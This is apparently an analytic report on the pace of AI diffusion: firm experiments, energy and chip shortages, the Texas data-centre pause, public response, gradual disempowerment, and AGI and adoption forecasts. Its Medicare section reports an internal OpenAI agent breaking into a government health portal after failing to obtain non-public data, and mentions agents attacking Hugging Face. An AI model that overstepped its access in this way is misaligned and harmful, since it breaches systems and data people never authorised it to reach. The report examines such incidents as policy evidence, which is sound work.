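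AI has the least to offer the manual trades until robots can do the work. It can shorten the planning, for example by drawing up wiring plans or ordering parts, which leaves electricians more time on site. But if electricians spend 20% of the week on paperwork and AI removes all of it, the same workforce can do only 25% more electrical work. AI could also direct less skilled workers, as in the first phase of the industrial explosion that Davidson and MacAskill describe. Apprenticeships could become shorter if AI taught the theory faster, but apprentices would still need practice with real wiring, and a licensing board would have to agree to the change.

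### Evidence from whole firms

Most experiments so far have compared individual workers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an early AI autocomplete tool to randomly chosen developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. Such trials can't measure how much the company gained. If developers with the tool send twice as much work to reviewers they share with the control group, the control group's work waits longer, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

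A better experiment would randomise whole firms, or divisions that don't share staff. For example, of 120 similar insurers, 30 could get AI tools, 30 could get the same tools plus consultants to help them reorganise, 30 could get the tools plus an AI system to plan the reorganisation, and 30 could wait a year for the tools. Researchers would then measure how many claims each firm settled per employee, how long customers waited and how many decisions the firm later had to reverse.

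If output rose by 5% in firms given only the tools and by 25% in firms that also had consultants, organisation would be the main limit. If firms with an AI planner also gained 25%, AI could supply the integration skills itself, as Patel and Byrnes would expect of a sufficiently capable system. If no group gained much, the main limit would be something else, perhaps the models or the law. It might be hard to recruit firms that would agree to wait, since METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

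Checking and manual work need separate tests. A firm could plant known errors in a sample of its documents and count how many its staff find alone, how many an AI reviewer finds alone, and how many they find together. A training college could give AI guidance to a random half of its apprentice electricians and measure how soon each group can wire a building without supervision and pass the same inspection.

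## Energy, chips and materials

Advanced AI runs on chips in data centres, so a firm with legal permission, skilled staff and a good plan still needs computing power. The supply chain for computing power runs from copper mines and chip factories to a connection to the electricity grid, and buyers now wait years for delivery at several points in it.

### Waiting times from mine to data centre

A company needs two to three years to get a data centre running, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Much of what the data centre depends on takes longer. The table combines the IEA's figures with others from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by currentclimatedp, a former reviewer of the agency's work. It also includes figures from Chey Tae-won, chairman of the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, as quoted in Digital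 Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. The figure for mines, from a University of Chicago commentary by Parmar, is the least reliable.

| Item | Wait | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| New source of critical minerals | 10 years or more | Copper supply could fall 30% short of demand by 2035 |
| Extra wafers (silicon discs) for memory chips | 4 to 5 years | Supply more than 20% short through 2030 |
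| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | Prices rose about tenfold from late 2024 to early 2026 |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Waits doubled in three years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Orders rose 70% in 2025 |
| New transmission lines | 4 to 8 years | Grid limits could delay about 20% of data-centre capacity planned to 2030 |

A developer can order most of these things at once, so a project takes as long as its slowest part. Suppose the building takes two and a half years, the transformers three, the memory two and the grid connection six. Halving the wait for the grid connection would open the data centre three years sooner, but getting the memory faster would not change the opening date.

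Shortages of different inputs don't necessarily add together. If there is enough memory for 80 of 100 planned data centres and enough power for 80, developers can still finish 80 by sending the memory to the sites that have power. The number falls towards 60 only if they can't match the memory to those sites.

### Copper and other minerals

Copper carries current inside a data centre and through most of the equipment that supplies it. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* reports an IEA projection of a possible 30% gap between copper supply and demand. The projection is best read as a warning, because a shortage would raise the price until some buyers gave up or mining and recycling companies produced more.

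If copper ran short, data centre owners would probably keep buying it. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs about $45 million per megawatt, including chips. If it used 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt at $12,000 a tonne, the copper would cost $360,000 per megawatt, or less than 1% of the total. Its owner could pay double without much trouble. Grid companies and electric car makers would find that harder, so a copper shortage would affect data centres mainly through longer waits for power lines.

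Suddenly losing a minor material could do more damage than a gradual shortage of copper. Chip factories cool their equipment with helium and have no good substitute for it. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers kept working by using their stocks and buying from other suppliers. Some power electronics also depend on minerals from a few producers, notably in China, and governments have already restricted trade in some of these minerals.

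### Memory and logic chips

An AI server needs logic chips to do the calculations and memory chips to hold the model and its data. In 2025 a shortage of advanced packaging, the final stage of production, limited the supply of high-end chips. High-bandwidth memory has since become the tighter limit. Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and place it beside the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor working.

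A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory switches 30 of every 100 wafers to high-bandwidth memory, those 30 yield only as many gigabytes as 10 did before, and the factory's total output falls by 20%. The AI boom has therefore made memory scarce for phones and laptops too.

SK Hynix leads the market for high-bandwidth memory. In July 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, 2026, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). In August he said the company expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, though nobody knew exactly how long it would last (Borecraft, 2026, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of*).

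Kwak knows his order book better than any outsider, but he also benefits when customers and investors expect a long shortage. He gave the July interview on the day SK Hynix shares began trading in New York. The bank UBS expects the main type of memory to stay in short supply until at least the second quarter of 2028, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Because both forecasts give minimum dates, they don't contradict Kwak, but they don't directly support 2030 either.

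South Korea plans to double its memory-chip capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. If their need for memory grew only that fast, it would still outgrow Korean capacity, and AI companies would have to keep outbidding other buyers for a larger share.

Chinese firms' supply of logic chips depends partly on American export controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, describes how these controls cut China off from the machines that other countries use to make the most advanced chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could still make AI chips with older machines, and had reportedly raised the share that worked from 20% to 40%, doubling its output of usable chips without a new factory.

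### Power equipment and the grid

Before a data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator must study whether existing lines and power stations can carry the load, and often has to build more. The IEA based its estimate of a 20% delay on the locations of planned data centres and on local congestion and connection times. The risk varies greatly by location. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW in total, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

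Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own electricity from gas. But turbines break down and need maintenance, and an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. A developer who orders turbines today may not get them until about 2031, so on-site gas is a quick solution mainly for companies that have already ordered them.

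Data centres can sometimes connect to the grid sooner if they agree to reduce their load when it is strained, because most grids are close to full only at certain hours. A data centre that switched off for 50 hours a year would lose less than 0.6% of its running time, which could be worthwhile if that let it open two years earlier.

### The pause in Texas

A lack of permits can also stop a data centre that has its chips and equipment. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data-centre projects seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and paused further approvals until the audit was complete (National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)). Opposition to data centres had been growing across the state.

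Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause exempted data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside the main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs.

More than 1,800 projects were seeking connections at the time. ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, while Texas's record peak demand was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The state's chief utility regulator had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers often apply in several places for one project. A 2025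 Texas law now requires them to disclose duplicate requests within the state, prove they control a site and pay most of the cost of grid upgrades. Developers submitted about 205 GW for the first group that ERCOT will study under its new rules, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

A few days after the order, the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. This second pause had limited effect. A Houston Chronicle review of 14 projects found that construction had continued at six or more (quoted in the blog Off the Kuff, *The data center pause is officially over*).

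Texas regulators resumed environmental permits for data centers about two weeks after Governor Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. ERCOT plans to report the audit's findings on 10 December, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause until legislators pass stricter laws, but she doubts she can stop projects already approved (Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*). A bill with majority support in the state senate would set rules from September 2027.

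An audit of about four months matters little to a developer who is already waiting three years for transformers. A pause that lasted until September 2027 would be more serious, especially if lenders withdrew while the rules were uncertain. The exemptions would reduce the effect, since a developer could switch to on-site power or build in another state.

### How much computing the extra electricity could supply

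The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA had projected 945 TWh in its 2025 report, so its estimate has hardly changed. The annual growth rate is:

(950 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.14, or 14%

A year has 8,760 hours, so the additional average load is:

(950 − 485) TWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 53 GW

That is roughly what 53 large nuclear reactors would supply if they ran continuously. It is also about a ninth of the load in the Texas queue, although the queue counts maximum loads, not averages. If the IEA's global figure is even roughly right, most of the load requested in Texas will not be in use by 2030.

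Computing can grow faster than its electricity supply because new chips do more calculations per unit of energy. With electricity growth of 14% a year and a 1.25-fold annual improvement in hardware efficiency, computing would grow about 1.4-fold a year (1.14 × 1.25). If better algorithms also let developers get the same result with a third as many calculations each year, effective compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year.

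This is an illustration, not a forecast. Both efficiency rates are uncertain, and the IEA counts all data centres, including those that store photographs and run websites. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| No additional electricity | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
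| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold, as at the start of GATE | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Electricity for AI-focused data centres only | 1.6 times | 4.7 times |

With no additional electricity, effective compute in 2030 would be about half as large. Growing 3.75-fold a year, it would reach the level it would otherwise have reached in 2030 about six months late. If algorithms improved only 1.7-fold a year, the delay would be about 11 months.

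The actual delay would probably be longer, because owners would have to scrap working chips to make room for more efficient ones, and researchers need computing to find better algorithms. But a shortage of electricity alone is unlikely to hold back AI for decades unless efficiency stops improving. Halving effective compute would also reduce AI's useful work by less than half, because people would drop the least valuable uses first and much of the remaining delay comes from checking and reorganisation.

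### Limits on training and limits on everyday use

Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together for months, usually on one site or a few closely connected ones. The campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle is building for OpenAI's Stargate project had about 618 megawatts in six finished buildings by September 2026. Few places can connect a load of that size quickly. Running a finished model for users is easier to spread out, because twenty 50-megawatt data centres can serve them about as well as one 1,000-megawatt centre.

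A computing shortage that affected only training would delay new models, but firms would go on adopting existing ones. The gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it would narrow because AI would improve more slowly. A shortage of computing for everyday use would slow diffusion directly, through higher prices or caps on use. This kind of shortage matters more than it used to, since the IEA finds that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to everyday use, as currentclimatedp reports.

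The amount of electricity needed for everyday AI use depends far more on how demanding each request is than on how many people use it. A simple question to a leading chatbot takes about 0.34 watt-hours. If a billion workers each asked 50 questions a day, 250 days a year, they would use about 4 TWh, less than 1% of what data centres use now. But agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If each request took 300 times as much, the total would be about 1,275 TWh, more than the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030.

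Efficiency gains could quickly shrink the 1,275 TWh figure. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and two more such years would bring the figure down to about 13 TWh. But developers have so far used much of the gain to offer more demanding kinds of work, and *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes the projected growth in electricity use to new uses such as agents.

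Ordinary firms show few signs of a computing shortage yet. The price that Ramp's customers paid to process text with AI was still falling in October 2026. AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers, so a falling price doesn't prove that computing is plentiful. But if a shortage of chips and power were already keeping most firms from using AI, we would expect prices to be rising.

### How long the shortages could last

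The best evidence that physical limits already matter is that the IEA raised its projection for 2030 by only 5 TWh, even though the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and plan to invest about 75% more in 2026. The agency also scaled back its most aggressive scenario for the next few years. Companies are investing money faster than suppliers can turn it into working data centres. GATE represents this problem with steep adjustment costs for computing hardware.

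Suppliers have good reasons to expand slowly. SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023, and some investors fear that South Korea's expansion will leave it with too many factories in the next downturn. Currentclimatedp expects manufacturers to expand existing plants modestly and build few new ones. The same post notes that data centres did not directly cause the surge in turbine orders, so even a collapse in AI spending might not clear the backlog. Once approved, a factory still takes about two years and needs trained people to build and run it.

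Yet high prices give both sides strong reasons to end the shortage. Analysts expected SK Hynix to earn more operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, a record year. Its American competitor Micron has raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion by 2035.

Data-centre owners can also afford expensive power. A data centre costing $45,000 per kilowatt works out at $9,000 per kilowatt a year over five years. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $700 a year. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by only about 7%, so a developer may well accept inefficient on-site turbines to open a year earlier.

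On-site power will probably ease the shortage but not end it. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of it, but only 5.6 GW was under construction when the IEA published its 2026 report. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. If that range refers to generating capacity, and owners build 30 to 70% more than they need, it would serve a load of roughly 9 to 21 GW, or between a sixth and two fifths of the extra 53 GW.

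Memory will probably stay in short supply until at least 2028, and Kwak's date of 2030 is plausible if AI spending keeps growing. Turbines and grid connections could stay scarce into the early 2030s in the most crowded places. The IEA also expects the limits to ease after 2030, and thinks electricity use could then grow faster than its central projection. These shortages would probably delay the fastest scenarios by a few years, especially those that need millions of agents or robots, but there is little reason to expect them to delay the modest uses most firms have today.

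Memory prices and manufacturers' shipments will together give an early sign of change. If prices fall while shipments rise, the factories have caught up with demand. If both fall, the shortage is ending because AI companies are buying less than expected. Yang and Li mention reports in July that Meta wanted to sell spare computing capacity, which would fit the second explanation, though one company's surplus is weak evidence.

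The delivery dates that turbine and transformer makers quote to new customers are a better guide to power supply than their total orders. In Texas, the number of gigawatts whose developers have paid for grid upgrades and begun to draw power will be more useful than the length of the connection queue. The price ordinary firms pay for a fixed piece of work, such as having an AI agent process 1,000 insurance claims to the same standard, will show whether these constraints affect them. If that price rose for a year while models kept improving, scarce computing would probably have begun to slow adoption.

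## Society as observer and participant

Prices and delivery dates show how fast the supply of computing power is growing. AI's effects on people are harder to follow, and many appear only once a system is in use. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) think no one can predict how AI will change society, but that people can study the changes as they happen.

Society is an observer that learns from AI's effects and responds to problems. If a hospital's software misses tumours, the hospital can withdraw it and a regulator can warn others. Society is also a participant, because its members change how fast AI spreads. Some speed it up, like the programmers who refused to work without AI in METR's experiment, or the investors who pay for data centres. Others slow it down by objecting to nearby data centres or voting for stricter rules.

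### The case for gradual release

A company that releases a slightly better model every few months gives schools, firms and regulators a small change to deal with each time. If it worked in secret for five years and then released the result, they would face all the changes at once. Gradual release also lets people find faults while the systems are still fairly weak. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same idea when they argue that society has many chances to intervene.

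This works only if people notice an effect and respond to it before the technology has spread much further. Suppose use of a new kind of agent doubles every six months. If people discover a fault after three months and regulators need another nine to act, use will have quadrupled by then. If the fault stays hidden a year longer, use will have grown 16-fold.

Governments can respond faster if they prepare. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events will make them revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. But this helps only if someone outside the AI laboratory finds out that the event has happened.

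### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long it can take to find out what an AI agent has done. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

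The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament. The last date is the date of the public announcement.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
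| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI found it while reviewing old records, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first noticed the message about 36 hours later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

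Even the government's first account was incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other websites, including the health institute's, appeared to have been "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the documents released in November describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute.

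Gradual release could not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. The agent was working in OpenAI's own tests, without the usual safeguards of public models. Releasing products in stages limits what customers can do with them, but not what a company's agents do on the internet before release.

On the other hand, the harm was small and OpenAI changed its practice. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). This is the company's own account of a single case, but supporters of gradual release hope for this kind of correction.

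The government has moved more slowly. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them creates no new duty yet, and the government plans its AI safety law for 2027. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

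### Progress that outsiders can't see

A laboratory can use a new model for its own research months before selling it, and the faster models improve, the more this delay hides from the public. Suppose a laboratory always releases a model three months after it starts using it. If its models' ability, on some measure, doubles every six months, the public sees models about 70% as capable as the laboratory's best. If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to one month, the public sees models only an eighth as capable.

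Sarma and colleagues consider the speed-up of AI research by AI the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability. They suggest revising plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Laboratories can best measure the speed-up, but each may be reluctant to publish the figure because competitors could exploit it and regulators might react. Sarma and colleagues call outsiders' estimates "far less reliable" and recommend that laboratories agree on a common way of measuring the speed-up, perhaps with the government's help.

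OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome a duty to report incidents. Such a duty would fill only part of this gap, because it would cover an agent that breaks into a website but not a laboratory where AI had taken over most of the research without any incident.

### When adoption outruns the response

Chen, whose adoption formula appeared earlier, built a model of what happens when firms automate faster than institutions can respond. Firms replace workers with AI, so less of the national income goes to wages. Workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do, so total spending falls. Firms then sell less than they expected and cut costs by automating more. New kinds of work for people push the other way. In symbols:

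change in s_L = −d·f − β·π + ρ

Here s_L is labour's share of income, d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated, and f is how strongly AI replaces labour in those tasks. π is the shortfall in sales, β is how strongly firms respond to it by automating, and ρ is the rate at which new work appears. If ρ is large enough, labour's share doesn't fall. If ρ is too small, the loop can reinforce itself.

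The harm from lost wages depends on how soon the government replaces them. If labour's share of income falls by 2 percentage points a year and the government replaces the lost income two years late, the gap reaches 4 points. If the share falls by 6 points a year, the same delay leaves a gap of 12 points, while a response within six months would keep it to 3.

Chen estimates that central banks can act within about six months and that existing unemployment insurance responds almost immediately, but these tools are the least suited to a permanent loss of office jobs. Chen puts new transfer programmes at one to three years, and retraining and similar reforms at three to ten.

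In the median of 2,000 model runs with varying assumptions, new work made up for the lost jobs. About 14% of the runs produced a crisis, which Chen defines as a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. The model is a stress test with some deliberately harsh assumptions, so the 14% is not an estimate of how likely a crisis is. For example, owners of capital spend only 15% of their income from it in the model, while the figure is 30 to 40% in the studies Chen cites.

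Chen also assumes very fast adoption by default. The S-curve has a growth rate of 2, which takes adoption from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years if the model counts time in years. The Census figures suggested roughly 6 to 12 years just for firms to start using AI. The proof behind Chen's threshold for a runaway loop also seems to contain a sign error. As printed, it makes the economy more stable when AI replaces labour more readily, the opposite of what the text says. The threshold is best ignored, but the simpler point that faster change makes a given delay more harmful doesn't depend on it.

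Chen also explains why such a crisis could be hard to predict. Firms would probably stop hiring before they dismissed anyone, and a job that nobody advertises barely shows up in the statistics. Output and profits could keep rising in the meantime. Chen's own data illustrate how hard the effects are to detect. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 where workers were more exposed to AI. But a similar pattern existed between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and the change between the two periods is not statistically significant.

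### Investors, booms and busts

Investors can speed AI up for years and then slow it abruptly. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models how this could happen without an outside shock. An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse, as in the 1980s. The paper uses "diffusion" to mean progress in one technology that helps related ones, as when better chips make better language models possible, rather than the spread of AI among firms.

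Each technology in their model grows along an S-curve, but its ceiling rises as related technologies develop:

du_i/dt = σ · max(0, Σ y_k − y_i)

Technology i has a present level y_i and a ceiling u_i. Related technologies, whose levels are y_k, raise that ceiling, and σ sets how strongly. In the full model, y also stands for demand. Demand that meets supply attracts investment, which adds to supply. The extra supply uses up the demand, and investment then falls.

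Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten technologies, each linked to five others. With σ at 0.001, the market overshot a little and then settled. With σ at 0.005 and everything else the same, it went through irregular booms and busts until demand collapsed to zero. Raising the rate of investment could have the same effect. Each boom looks justified because the potential market really is growing, but investors build supply faster than demand recovers.

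This shows that a boom and bust is possible, but not that one is likely for AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate the behaviour and did not fit them to AI. Their main real-world comparison is the visual resemblance to trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Their advice that governments restrain investment and encourage the sharing of knowledge between technologies is also hard to reconcile with their full model, in which stronger links between technologies can cause the instability.

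An AI bust would delay new models more than the use of existing ones. If suppliers survived, firms might pay less for existing models because data centres would have spare capacity.

### Public opposition and what it slows

Many people would prefer AI to spread more slowly, or at least to be more restricted. In a JWS Research poll in August 2026, taken before respondents knew about the Medicare breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity and 28% were conflicted (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour, though, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still use it at work every day.

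Organised groups have more direct influence. At the Australian inquiry, arts and media organisations opposed relaxing copyright law to let AI companies train on books and music. The head of the recording industry's association said artists would be "the roadkill in the rush to this AI deal". Trade unions can bargain over how firms use AI, and Chen notes that they could also win workers a share of the gains through higher pay or shorter hours. That might make workers more willing to accept AI, but it would give employers less reason to buy it.

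Opposition can also spread from one issue to another. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals, although the agent's behaviour was unrelated to where OpenAI's computers were. In Texas, local opposition had already helped cause the governor's pause on grid connections.

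Strict copyright law and limits on large training runs mainly delay new models, while union agreements and phased introduction in fields such as banking or health care mainly slow the adoption of AI. A shortage of data centres can delay new models and slow adoption.

A pause in training, like a shortage of computing for training, gives firms time to catch up. But a pause in release alone widens the gap between what the laboratory knows and what the public knows if the laboratory keeps using the finished model for research. Safety work can also slow progress without a formal pause. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making its models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Some of that power would otherwise have gone to training more capable models or serving customers.

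### Whether slow change is safer

The case for gradual release assumes that society will still be able to correct problems when it sees them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even slow progress in AI could take away that ability, even if no AI system rebels or seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways people keep the economy and the state working for them. The first is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or choose what to buy. The second works without anyone intending it, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In their view, people underestimate the second because they have never lived without it.

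AI could weaken people's influence over the economy and government. A firm may have to replace its accountants with AI to keep up with competitors that have already done so, even if it isn't trying to reduce human influence. If most firms do the same, strikes become less effective and households have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public debate that might have restrained them.

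In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

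The obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. They would still have votes, and many would own shares in the companies that profit. AI systems that did what their users wanted could also warn people and argue on their behalf. Governments in democracies already take great care not to offend pensioners, even though pensioners do no paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in another, so voters who want to protect jobs may face media and parties shaped by companies that want to cut those jobs. The example of pensioners is also less reassuring than it seems, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that votes and property would lose their force before people used them to change the rules. They make a stronger case that slow change could go wrong in this way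 than that it probably will.

It isn't clear whether labour's position has already weakened. Kulveit and colleagues say that the share of American GDP paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, while Chen uses a series for American business in which labour's share has fallen by about 19% since 1960. A fall in that share would not by itself show that people were losing political influence. A better warning sign would be a government getting much less of its revenue from wages and household spending, then becoming less responsive to voters on issues where they disagreed with AI companies.

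## Forecasts of diffusion speed and the scenarios they imply

How long governments have to prepare for advanced AI depends on dates that forecasters disagree about by decades, partly because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists forecast when it will measurably change productivity and jobs. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2030 but most firms take until 2045 to reorganise around it, a researcher who predicted AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicted little effect on jobs before 2040 could both be right.

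Forecasters also disagree about the speed of diffusion and about "takeoff" (how fast AI would keep improving after reaching human level). If takeoff is fast but diffusion is slow, a laboratory could have AI far beyond human ability while the economy still looks normal. Modest improvements in AI could transform the economy if takeoff is gradual and diffusion is fast.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The word "slow" can mislead, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which most economists would call explosive.

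### Published forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel's dates for AGI come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and its adoption forecasts come from a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results of that survey. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

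For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and others. The paper also cites estimates from the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on tasks from their own fields.

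| Who | When | What they forecast | Central date or rate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Feasibility only, not adoption |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | Feasibility only, not adoption |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
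| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system, by the site's own tests | October 2032 | None |
| Three authors of AI 2027 | 2025 | AI does virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply | 2030, 2033 and 2035 | None |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | Success rate on most text-based tasks by 2030 | 88–97% | Recent trends continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2025 | Share of US work hours with help from generative AI in 2030 | 18% | None |
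| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2025 | Driverless share of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030 | 20% | None |
| Economists in Karger's survey | October 2025 – February 2026 | US economic growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 | 2.5% a year in both periods | None |
| Economists in Karger's survey | October 2025 – February 2026 | US economic growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49 | 3.3% and 3.5% a year | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
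| AI experts in Karger's survey | October 2025 – February 2026 | US economic growth in 2045–49 | 5.3% a year | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| OECD | 2025 | AI's addition to labour productivity growth over ten years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Countries highly exposed to AI |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | AI's addition to the level of US GDP by 2035 | 1.5% | None |

Forecasts for AGI range from 2030 to 2050, partly because the definitions differ. Metaculus needs tests it can check, and Sarma and colleagues note that these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Some researchers set the bar lower still. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 22% said AI could already do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

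The median panellist gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the panel's date of 2050 is the halfway point within that 80%. This implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% only after that date.

The panel's experts also predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress fitted best, according to a correction noted under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. Their average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger reports this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but an expert who was certain that progress would fall just short of that scenario might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it.

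The adoption forecasts can already be compared with data. Generative AI helped with 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. To reach the panel's forecast of 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year, slightly slower than it has so far. The economists in Karger's survey expected only 10.1% in 2030, which the share would pass in about three years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year. However, their baseline for 2024 was 3.35%, so they may have had a somewhat stricter measure in mind.

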